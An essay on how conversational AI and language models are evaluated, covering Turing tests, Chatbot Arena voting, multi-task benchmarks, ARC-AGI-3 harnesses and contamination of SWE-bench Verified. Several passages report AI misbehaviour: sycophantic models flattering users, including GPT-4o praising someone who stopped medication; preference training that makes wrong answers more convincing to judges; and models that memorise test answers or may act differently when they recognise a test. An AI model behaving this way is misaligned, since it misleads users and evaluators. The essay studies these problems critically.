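Shieber, a computer scientist who served as a referee, thought the programs were poor and that the rules had protected them. Many used ELIZA's methods, such as repeating the judge's words with the pronouns changed. Weintraub's topic was "whimsical conversation", so even nonsense from his program fit the topic. Shieber called this "PARRY's finesse". He asked Weintraub how a judge could have exposed the program, and Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, which the rules did not allow.

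He also objected that such a contest could not guide research. He imagined a prize in Leonardo da Vinci's time for the highest flight under human power. Somebody wins with springs on his shoes, and the next year's entrants build bigger springs, while the studies of birds and anatomy that will eventually matter win nothing. Weintraub won again in 1992 with the same strategy.

Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that people had discussed Turing's test for decades without anybody trying it, and that running it raised practical questions that had to be answered. This is a fair defence of holding the first contest, but the judges' verdicts in 1991 were better evidence about the judges and the rules than about the programs. The organisers dropped the topic restriction in 1995, which removed one of Shieber's objections.

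### The 2025 Turing test

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a much better experiment. The participants, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers, took turns as interrogator and as human witness. The interrogator held two conversations on a split screen, one with a person and one with a program, and could ask anything. After five minutes, the interrogator had to choose which was the human. A program indistinguishable from people would be chosen half the time.

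The language models received one of two prompts. The basic prompt was an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human, with some background such as recent news. The persona prompt added the character of a rather introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, doesn't know much about the world and mostly replies in fewer than five words. The table shows how often interrogators took each program for the human over 1,023 games.

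| Program | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

ELIZA served as a check on whether interrogators could detect a weak program. If they had been guessing, they would have judged it to be the human in about half its games, but they did so in only 23 per cent. In both groups, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with the persona over the real person more often than chance would explain.

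Jones and Bergen conclude, on strong evidence, that GPT-4.5 passed the standard form of the test. They call the test a measure of humanlikeness, and of whether a program could stand in for a person in a short conversation without anyone noticing, which matters for both fraud and jobs. They don't conclude from the result that GPT-4.5 is intelligent.

Critics have long argued that Turing's test measures the judges' gullibility. Shieber cites the philosopher Ned Block, who thought the test inadequate because it depends only on the ability to fool people. Jones and Bergen found some support for this. Several interrogators took ELIZA for the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they did not expect of an AI system. Only about 12 per cent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61 per cent included small talk. Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something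 strange or tried a known trick for overriding a model's instructions, methods of the sort the Loebner rules had banned.

The persona also resembles PARRY's trick, since nobody expects a bored teenager to explain much. Jones and Bergen answer that a trick can't be the whole explanation, because the program had to seem more human than a real person the judge was talking to at the same time. That is a good reply to the charge that the result is spurious. But GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge and reasoning ability with both prompts, and its success rate rose from 36 to 73 per cent when the researchers changed its manner. This suggests that the verdicts mostly measured something other than knowledge and reasoning ability.

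### Ratings from people who know it is a machine

Most developers need to know whether a program's replies are good, not whether it passes for human. For a time, many researchers judged replies with BLEU and similar scores, which measure how much of a reply's wording matches a reference reply. These scores suit conversation even less than translation. For example, if the remark is "Do you want to see a film tonight?" and the reference reply is "No, I have to work late," a sensible reply such as "Sure, what's on?" scores zero because it shares no words with the reference, while "Yes, I have to work late" scores high despite making little sense.

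In 2016 Chia-Wei Liu, Ryan Lowe and colleagues published *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, which compared several automatic scores with people's ratings of replies. The scores correlated only weakly with the ratings for conversations from Twitter, and hardly at all for technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Scores based on word vectors were not much better than those based on shared words. The scores did poorly because they compared each reply with a single reference reply, which could not represent all the sensible things a person might say next.

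Amazon had customers rate conversational programs in the Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams announced in 2016. Owners of an Alexa device could ask to chat, and Amazon connected them to one of the teams' programs without naming the team. Afterwards, the device asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how they felt about speaking with that program again. The goal was a program that could hold an engaging conversation for 20 minutes. The University of Washington's entry won the 2017 final with an average score of 3.17 and conversations of a little over ten minutes.

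Amazon's teams all drew users from the same large public, which solved a problem that had defeated the live ATIS tests of 1992, where each team had recruited its own. But a single rating reflected everything that affected the conversation, including speech recognition errors and the customer's mood, as well as the program's replies. People also use rating scales differently, which is an old weakness of such ratings.

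### How Chatbot Arena works

Translation researchers had dealt with that weakness by having raters compare outputs instead of scoring them, and Chatbot Arena did the same for conversation. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traces the site to a group of researchers from several universities who launched it in 2023. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain the procedure:

1. A visitor types any question or request.
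2. The site sends it to two models and displays their answers side by side, labelled A and B.
3. The visitor can continue the conversation with both, then votes for A, for B, for a tie, or for "both are bad".
4. Only then does the site reveal the models' names. It discards conversations in which a name has slipped out earlier.

The site converts the votes into ratings with the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952. Each model has a rating *R*, and the probability that a voter prefers A to B depends only on the difference:

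P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)).

If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to that power is 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is 0.64, so the formula predicts that A will get about 64 per cent of the votes. More than a third of the voters would still prefer the lower-rated model. The calculation also works backwards, so if A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, its lead is 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or 100 points. With many models, a program searches for the set of ratings that best fits all the votes.

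The formula lets the site compare models that have never been matched directly. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76 per cent of the time. This assumes that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Chiang's team compared GPT-4 with an open model, Llama 2, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with a language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7 per cent of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53.3 per cent on film recommendations. By the arena's formula, that is a lead of nearly 600 points on the first topic and about 20 on the second. A model's overall rating therefore depends heavily on what visitors ask.

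### The case for votes

Votes still have advantages over a fixed test. The questions come from people who want an answer, and they are varied. Chiang's team sorted them into about 600 topics, the largest of which made up only 1 per cent of the total. Most questions are new, so developers can't train a model on the answers in advance. Nobody has to write a reference answer, so voters can judge responses to requests with no single right answer, such as those for poems or advice.

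Comparisons also seem steadier than ratings. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed during that time. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. The same voters became harsher over time, as far as network addresses could identify them. Yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

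Chen and colleagues think people's standards rose as better models appeared. Visitors may also have begun to ask harder questions. The researchers allowed for this with labels for language and difficulty, but without the text of the questions, they couldn't rule it out completely. Either way, an average of 3.8 one year may not mean the same as 3.8 the next, though the order of two models is more likely to hold.

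To check the quality of the votes, Chiang's team had graduate students judge 160 of the comparisons again, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up the facts. The students agreed with the original voters 73 to 83 per cent of the time, and with each other 79 to 90 per cent. These figures are weaker evidence of careful voting than they seem, because GPT-4-Turbo was one of the two models in every comparison and usually won. Two people who always voted for it would have agreed every time. The students also preferred GPT-4-Turbo more often than the public did, and Chiang and colleagues attributed most of this gap to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors.

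### What else moves votes

Voters who don't check the facts have to judge answers by something else, and in August 2024 the arena's researchers measured how much style influenced the votes. They added terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for the differences between two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. The fitted formula estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of winning, and the models' ratings excluded those effects. Length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped in the ranking, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In 2025 the researchers made a similar correction for tone, after finding that voters favoured very positive answers.

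Such corrections are useful but can't be exact. A long answer may win because it looks thorough or because it contains something the short one left out, and the formula treats both cases alike. If good models tend to write longer answers, the correction removes some of the credit they deserve. It also covers only the features someone thought to count, and it can't correct for who votes. Chiang's team expected the voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers, and 77 per cent of the early conversations were in English.

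The arena, now called Arena, had become a large business by 2026. It reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes (Arena, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, writes that its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, so the companies it ranks are also its potential customers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticised Arena for letting some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result.

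Its top scores are now close. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on the rankings, lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1527 points in the third week of November, followed by two other Gemini 4 models with 1520 and 1513. By the formula, the first should win only about 52 per cent of votes against the third. The models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of one another. In September, 凤凰网 reported a margin of error of 5 points for the leading model after 27,000 votes, so the order of models this close means little.

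The ranking can miss large differences between models near the top. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, had 1503 points, the same as the company's older Claude Opus 4.6, even though the newer model is far better at long and difficult tasks. Presumably most arena questions don't require that ability, or voters can't see the difference in a single answer.

### Training on approval

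Models are also trained with rewards based on the same kind of human preferences used to rank them, so they learn to exploit any bias in those preferences. The bias that has caused the most concern is that people prefer answers that agree with them. This leads to *sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic examined a large set of human preferences that developers had used for training. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views, even after the researchers allowed for other qualities. The researchers also tested five assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. In one test they asked for comments on the same argument in messages that said the user either liked or disliked it. The assistants were more positive when the user liked it. This kind of test needs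 no voters, because any consistent change in the assessment must come from the user's remark.

OpenAI ran into the problem on a large scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model extravagantly praising bad ideas. In one widely shared conversation, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days.

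OpenAI said that it had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, outsiders cannot tell how much of the effect came from the buttons. It is clearer how the testing failed. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the test and trial results.

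Later experiments suggest that users would not have corrected the problem by voting. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They then had participants discuss personal conflicts with either an agreeable model or a less agreeable one. Those who talked to the agreeable model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

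Preference training can also make factual errors harder to spot. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people limited time to judge a model's answers to questions about long texts, before and after the model was trained on human feedback. The training made the model no better at the task, but the share of wrong answers that judges approved rose by 24 percentage points, so a vote would have shown an improvement. On programming problems, the share rose by 18 points.

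## Benchmarks for models that do every task

Until about 2018, a metric usually belonged to one task. Speech researchers used word error rate, translation researchers used BLEU, and question-answering researchers used F1. *Evaluation and Assessment as Complementary Frameworks* (Antoine, 2026) describes how this changed. Researchers used to start with a narrow task, annotate data for it, often design the system around it, and score the output with a suitable measure. BERT and similar models changed only part of this, because developers still trained them further for each task and could keep the old tests. Once GPT-3 and its successors could attempt almost any task from a prompt, researchers began to choose tasks and tests according to what the model could do.

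Researchers use some old metrics for purposes they don't suit. ROUGE, from 2004, counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. It worked tolerably for short news summaries, which mostly reused the article's own sentences. Antoine points out that researchers now also report it as evidence that a model's statements are true, although, as with BLEU, one wrong word may barely lower the score. Some tasks have no sensible reference. If a user asks for slides on the most relevant figures in a long financial report, two competent people would choose different figures and draw different charts.

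### From GLUE to HELM

One way to test a general system is to pool many tasks and average the scores. GLUE, which Alex Wang and colleagues released in 2018, combined nine tasks on English sentences. They included judging whether a sentence was grammatical, whether a film review was favourable, and whether one sentence entailed another (as in MultiNLI). Teams trained their systems on each task's examples and uploaded the systems' answers to a website that held the correct labels. The answers were easy to extract because a system trained for a task could only choose among that task's labels.

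The overall score was the plain average of the nine task scores, so a task with 146 test examples counted as much as one with about 390,000. The scores were also in different units. Random guessing earned about 0 on the grammar task, which was scored by correlation, but about 50 on a two-way choice scored by accuracy. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) quotes a related complaint from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, that 80 per cent accuracy may be enough for classifying irises, but deciding whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat requires 99 per cent or more.

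SuperGLUE followed in 2019 with eight harder tasks, four of them question answering. MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, dropped the training step. It has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The evaluator gives the model five sample questions with their answers, then a new question with options A to D and the word "Answer:". In the original method, the evaluator compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters and takes the most probable letter as its answer.

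Other evaluators compare the probabilities of the full answers, or have the model write a reply and use a program to search it for a letter. (A badly written program would score "A quick calculation gives C" as A.) In 2023 Hugging Face, which ran a public ranking of open models, compared three scoring programs then in use. LLaMA-65B got about 64 per cent on MMLU with two of them and 49 per cent with the third, which compared full answers. The method of averaging also affects the score. Evaluators often pool all the questions, so law, with about 1,500, can count fifteen times as much as abstract algebra, which like many subjects has only about 100.

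Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford released HELM in 2022, partly to make language models easier to compare. They tested 30 models on the same main tasks with standard prompts. Previously, developers had on average tested a model on only 18 per cent of those tasks, so many models had hardly any results in common. Besides accuracy, HELM tested, for example, whether a model's confidence matched how often it was right, whether typing errors made its answers worse, and how long it took to answer.

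### Weights and win rates

A suite's creators have to decide how much each task counts, and that decision can determine the winner. The table shows two invented models.

| | Translation | Mathematics | Law | Equal weights | Mathematics counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 84 | 78.0 | 73.5 |
| Model B | 80 | 80 | 68 | 76.0 | 77.0 |

Neither model changed between the last two columns. Equal weights imply that a point in law is worth exactly as much as a point in mathematics, which is unlikely to be true for any particular user. Adding a second mathematics test would also give mathematics more weight, even if nobody had decided that it was more important.

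HELM avoided averaging scores in different units by ranking models on their *mean win rate*, the share of other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. Under this method, adding models to the ranking can reverse the order of two models already in it. Suppose A beats B on two tasks out of three and does very badly on the last. If they are the only models, A's win rate is 67 per cent and B's is 33. Then two weaker models join, which lose to both A and B on the first two tasks, and on the last beat A but lose to B. A's win rate stays at 67 per cent, but B's rises to 78, so B takes first place although neither model's answers have changed. A 2025 edition of HELM went back to averaging scores.

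### How long the suites lasted

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 benchmarks, defines saturation as the point where a benchmark can no longer reliably separate the leading models. The saturation dates below are approximate because researchers often declared the older suites beaten when a system passed an estimate of human performance, rather than at saturation.

| | Released | Best score at release | What happened next |
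|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | Systems passed the human estimate in about a year |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | about 71 | Systems passed the human estimate by January 2021 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% | By mid-2024, leading models from three companies scored 88 to 89% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% | By September, one model scored 99.9% with an adapted setup |

HELM has no such date because Stanford kept replacing its tasks. According to the same study, if a saturated benchmark was a valid test, people can consider the task solved. But developers still need to compare their models, so they move to a harder test.

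### ARC-AGI-3 and the model's setup

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games on a grid of coloured cells, with no words or numbers. Nobody tells the model the rules or the goal. It takes one action at a time, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell, and must work out how to win from the results. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) scores each completed level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful player needed by the number the model used, then squaring the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the player gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent.

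Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a model matches the human player on the first level, needs twice as many actions on the second and third, and then gets stuck. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 0.15, or 15 per cent,

although it completed three-fifths of the levels. The squaring separates efficient play from near-random searching, as the Foundation intended. It also makes early progress hard to see. The best model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, which doesn't mean that it completed only one level in two hundred.

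Scores then rose fast, but how much they rose depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that shows the model each screen and passes back its action. The Foundation had deliberately chosen a minimal one. It found that a harness built by researchers who had studied a few of the games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. Such a score partly measures the ingenuity of the people who built the harness.

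OpenAI's engineers found a different problem when they read the records of GPT-5.6 Sol's games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed the settings to keep the reasoning and to summarise long records instead of cutting them. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. These settings contain no hints about the games, and OpenAI uses them in its own products, so the Foundation's objection to handcrafted harnesses applies much less to them.

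The Foundation now publishes results for both setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that kept its reasoning. Its scores on the standard harness ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how hard it was set to think, but with the adapter every setting scored at least 96.7 per cent. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 per cent on the standard harness and 100 per cent with the adapter, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The new model scored less than eight points higher than the old one on the standard harness, while using the adapter raised its score by nearly thirty points.

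A score therefore measures a model together with its setup. ARC-AGI-3 is saturated according to the adapted scores but not the standard ones. The adapted score is more useful for judging what OpenAI's products can do, while the standard score is better for comparing companies because everyone gets the same interface. Even so, that interface may suit one company's training better than another's.

Contest entries show how much builders can add to a model. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 per cent. Another entrant scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard with an open model, compressed to run for nine hours on a single graphics card with no internet access. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, attributes that result to a combination of many design and training choices, including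 files where the agents recorded confirmed rules and rejected guesses. Frieder built the system for these puzzles, so the score is not evidence that the open model rivals GPT-6.2 Astra at anything else.

### What the tests measure

Even a test with perfectly reproducible scores can lack *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. Raji and colleagues argue that GLUE and similar suites lack it when people present them as tests of general ability. GLUE stands for "General Language Understanding Evaluation", but its creators started with 30 suggestions from an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped tasks with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. They did not base their choice on a theory of what language understanding consists of. The resulting suite was all in English, included little on negation, and mixed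 knowledge of the language with knowledge of the world.

When Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the estimated human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues compare suites like SuperGLUE to a museum in a children's book that claims to contain everything in the world, and they don't think adding more tasks would help. They want benchmarks to cover specific, well-described tasks, and researchers to study broader abilities in other ways, for instance by analysing errors or removing parts of a system to see what each contributes.

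Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic about measuring broad concepts. They borrow a four-level method from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things like democracy. For "following instructions", the first level is the *background concept*, the loose idea with all its meanings. The second is an explicit definition, for example "meets every stated requirement and does nothing the user ruled out". The third is the instrument, perhaps 500 requests and a program that checks the replies. The fourth is the measurement itself, such as 84 per cent.

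Separating the levels lets a critic accept the definition and still object that the 500 requests include only requirements a program can check, such as word counts. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, observes that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the loose idea to the instrument. When they do, a critic can't tell whether a disagreement is about the test or the meaning of the word.

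Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how common such gaps are. Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences. About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53.4 per cent gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

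They also describe how a convenient source of questions can limit a test. Some benchmarks reuse a mathematics exam that pupils sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is little evidence of how well a model handles larger ones. The review's figures are somewhat rough. One expert coded most of the papers, and where two did, their agreement after correcting for chance was a moderate 0.52. The review also left out benchmarks that companies published outside conferences. But an error of several points in either direction would hardly change the overall findings.

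### Do broad scores track real ability?

One reply to these critics is that the scores have tracked real improvements in capability. GPT-3 scored 44 per cent on MMLU. Less than three years later GPT-4 scored 86 per cent, and people who used both could tell that it was more capable. Raji and colleagues themselves note that BERT's results on GLUE were the first evidence that it was a breakthrough.

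Statistical evidence also supports this reply. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues compared dozens of open models on several standard benchmarks and found that a single common factor accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in their scores. A model that does well on one of these tests usually does well on the others, so their average tracks something general, at least across models that differ greatly in size and training.

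The same finding makes it harder to tell whether individual tests measure what their labels claim. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning should correlate with scores on other mathematics tests, which psychologists call *convergent* validity, and less with scores on tests of, say, medical knowledge, which they call *discriminant* validity. When scores on all the tests rise together, a higher mathematics score may only mean that the model is larger. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that many tests of AI safety correlated strongly with general capability. A developer could therefore report progress on safety after only training a more capable model.

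The reply is also weaker for individual models than for long-term trends. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, and finished a Pokémon game, while scoring 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who judged its ability to plan from that score would have badly underestimated it. A broad average can reliably show whether the models of 2026 are better than those of 2023 and still be a poor guide to which of two current models to use for a particular job.

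People who make such choices seem to have reached a similar view. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks, or decided against using them, in their work. Academics generally accepted public benchmarks as measures of research progress, but people who built products or worked on policy often found them inadequate for important decisions. They might reject a model for a low score, but a high score wasn't enough for them to adopt it, and several teams had written private tests closer to their own use. Nineteen interviews, all in the United States, can't show how widespread this is. The doubts about using benchmarks for policy matter, though, because benchmarks help determine which general models pose systemic risks under the European Union's AI Act.

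Antoine proposes that researchers stop using scores to answer every question. He uses *evaluation* to mean measuring performance, which shows whether one model does better than another, and *assessment* to mean studying how and why a model works or fails. Assessment includes examining a model's internal workings, testing specific behaviours and watching people use it. OpenAI's work on ARC-AGI-3 illustrates the difference. The score of 13.3 per cent was an evaluation. Averaging more results would not have explained it, but the engineers found the cause by reading the games. Antoine would keep benchmarks, which the field needs for comparisons, but he thinks researchers neglect assessment because its findings don't reduce to a number that another paper can beat.

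### Old concerns and new checklists

Few of these complaints are new. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers on evaluation from 1981 to 2024 and sorted their criticisms into 22 recurring concerns. They then looked at which ones researchers had stopped discussing. Seven had no paper from 2022 to 2024:

- shortcuts in datasets;
- the balance between measured performance and linguistic theory;
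- whether metrics capture grammar and meaning;
- whether a metric that works for one task works for another;
- whether results on particular tasks support broader claims about a model;
- the reliability of significance tests;
- the thresholds and sample sizes that those tests use.

The fourth and fifth are surprising omissions, because general models made both problems worse. ROUGE's new uses are an example of the fourth problem, and calling SuperGLUE a milestone toward general AI is an example of the fifth.

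The zeros call for some caution because the review includes only 80 papers from those three years. A concern that normally came up in 3 per cent of papers would be missing from a batch of that size about one time in eleven by chance. The subjects had not vanished from the field, either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, for example, dealt with dataset shortcuts in 2024. The review also stops before Bean's and Wallach's 2025 papers. The review is better evidence that attention moved elsewhere, since the share of papers on reproducing results rose from 1.7 to 15.0 per cent, while the share on whether better scores lead to better results in practice fell from 8.5 to 2.5 per cent.

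Dhar and colleagues also examined the checklists that authors fill in when they submit papers to two of the main venues. The list from the Association for Computational Linguistics addresses eight of the 22 concerns, and the one from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, addresses six. Neither has a specific item on construct validity. Both cover statistical testing, but Bean's figure of 16 per cent, from papers at many of the same conferences, makes it hard to believe that researchers stopped writing about it because it had become routine.

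## Four ways a score can mislead: leaks, repeated testing, chance and test recognition

A benchmark can test the right ability with a fair scoring rule and still give a misleading score. The model's training data may have included the questions. Its developer may have tested many versions and reported the luckiest one. Two models' scores may differ by no more than chance would produce. Some recent models can also recognise a test, and may behave differently when they do.

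### How test questions leak

The DARPA speech contests, TREC and WMT used new test material each time, so the organisers could publish it after each contest. Benchmarks such as MMLU keep the same questions for years. Researchers post the questions and answers online, other people copy them, and developers train language models on text collected from the web. The presence of test material in a model's training data is called *contamination*. Reiter (2024), in *Challenges in Evaluating LLMs*, wrote that publishing test data on the code-sharing site GitHub had been good practice two years earlier, but that nobody should still do it.

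Developers can search their training data for long word sequences that also occur in a benchmark, and delete the matches. Some benchmarks include a *canary string*, a unique code that makes copies easier to find. But a search for exact matches misses reworded questions. Most companies also keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to look for signs of contamination in the model's answers.

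One way is to write a new test that closely matches the old one and see whether scores drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* for GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Human annotators looked at three of the old problems and wrote new ones of similar difficulty without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where the answers differed. The final set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

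A drop in scores is evidence of contamination only if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, so the team checked this in several ways. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two older models, whose training data predated GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets.

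Some newer models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems. Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models showed a drop, while the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little or none. Scores also tended to drop more for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the old test, which suggests that these models had partly memorised it.

The leading models may have done well because their developers removed the old problems from the training data, or because the models could solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, an equal score on a rewritten test shows only that any leak made little difference to the score, not that there was no leak. A drop doesn't prove that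 a model has only memorised answers, either. Phi-2 did 6 per cent worse on GSM1k but still solved more than half of it.

Evaluators can also test for contamination without writing new questions. Yonatan Oren and colleagues proposed a method in 2024 that uses the order of the questions in the published file, which for many benchmarks is arbitrary. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in 99 shuffled orders. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of getting the highest probability. Oren's team tested five openly available models and found little evidence of widespread contamination. However, the method can miss questions that leaked one at a time from different web pages, and it requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

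Another method compares a model's results on problems published before and after its training. LiveCodeBench, which Naman Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, allows this comparison by recording when each of its programming problems first appeared in a contest. DeepSeek's coding models did much worse on problems that the website LeetCode had published since September 2023. Some other models' scores stayed fairly steady, which suggests that the newer problems weren't simply harder.

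### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, from 2023, consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a report and the project's code, and has to write a fix. The evaluator runs tests that failed before the original programmers fixed the bug, and tests that passed and should still pass. The model never sees these tests. Many of the problems turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500. Scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard part of announcements of new models.

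OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in the previous six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these problems.

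The most common flaw was a test that accepted only fixes written in a particular way. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report didn't mention, so a working fix that used another name failed. Other tests checked for things nobody had asked for. In one problem, the bug report described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three faults.

About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. A model that failed all of these and solved the rest would score 83.6 per cent, less than three points above the best score at the time. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which also gives an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of the problems had errors. OpenAI's audit implies at least 16 per cent, even though it covered only the problems that o3 had trouble with.

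Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly specify. The model wrote in its reasoning that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, a detail from the published release notes.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, with up to 15 messages for each. All three, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. GPT-5 had the answers while it asked the questions, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 had not revealed too much. The reproduced details are convincing evidence that all three models had seen some of the problems in training, but they don't show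 how many points each model gained as a result.

The two faults also made each other worse. A model that has never seen the original fix has almost no chance of guessing a name like `get_annotation`, but one that has memorised the fix can pass. As scores approached the limit set by the flawed tests, further gains depended increasingly on what a model had memorised.

### Private tests and outside checks

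OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks. It also called for more tests that experts write privately. A private test keeps questions out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from finding its mistakes. Niu and Penn could count the wrong labels in ATIS because they had the data. If SWE-bench Verified had been secret, only its owner could have discovered that a test required a function name the task didn't mention.

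Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Leaderboard operators would publish audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a separate score on any cleaner subset of the problems. The owner of a private test could publish much of this without revealing the questions, though readers would still have to trust the owner's account.

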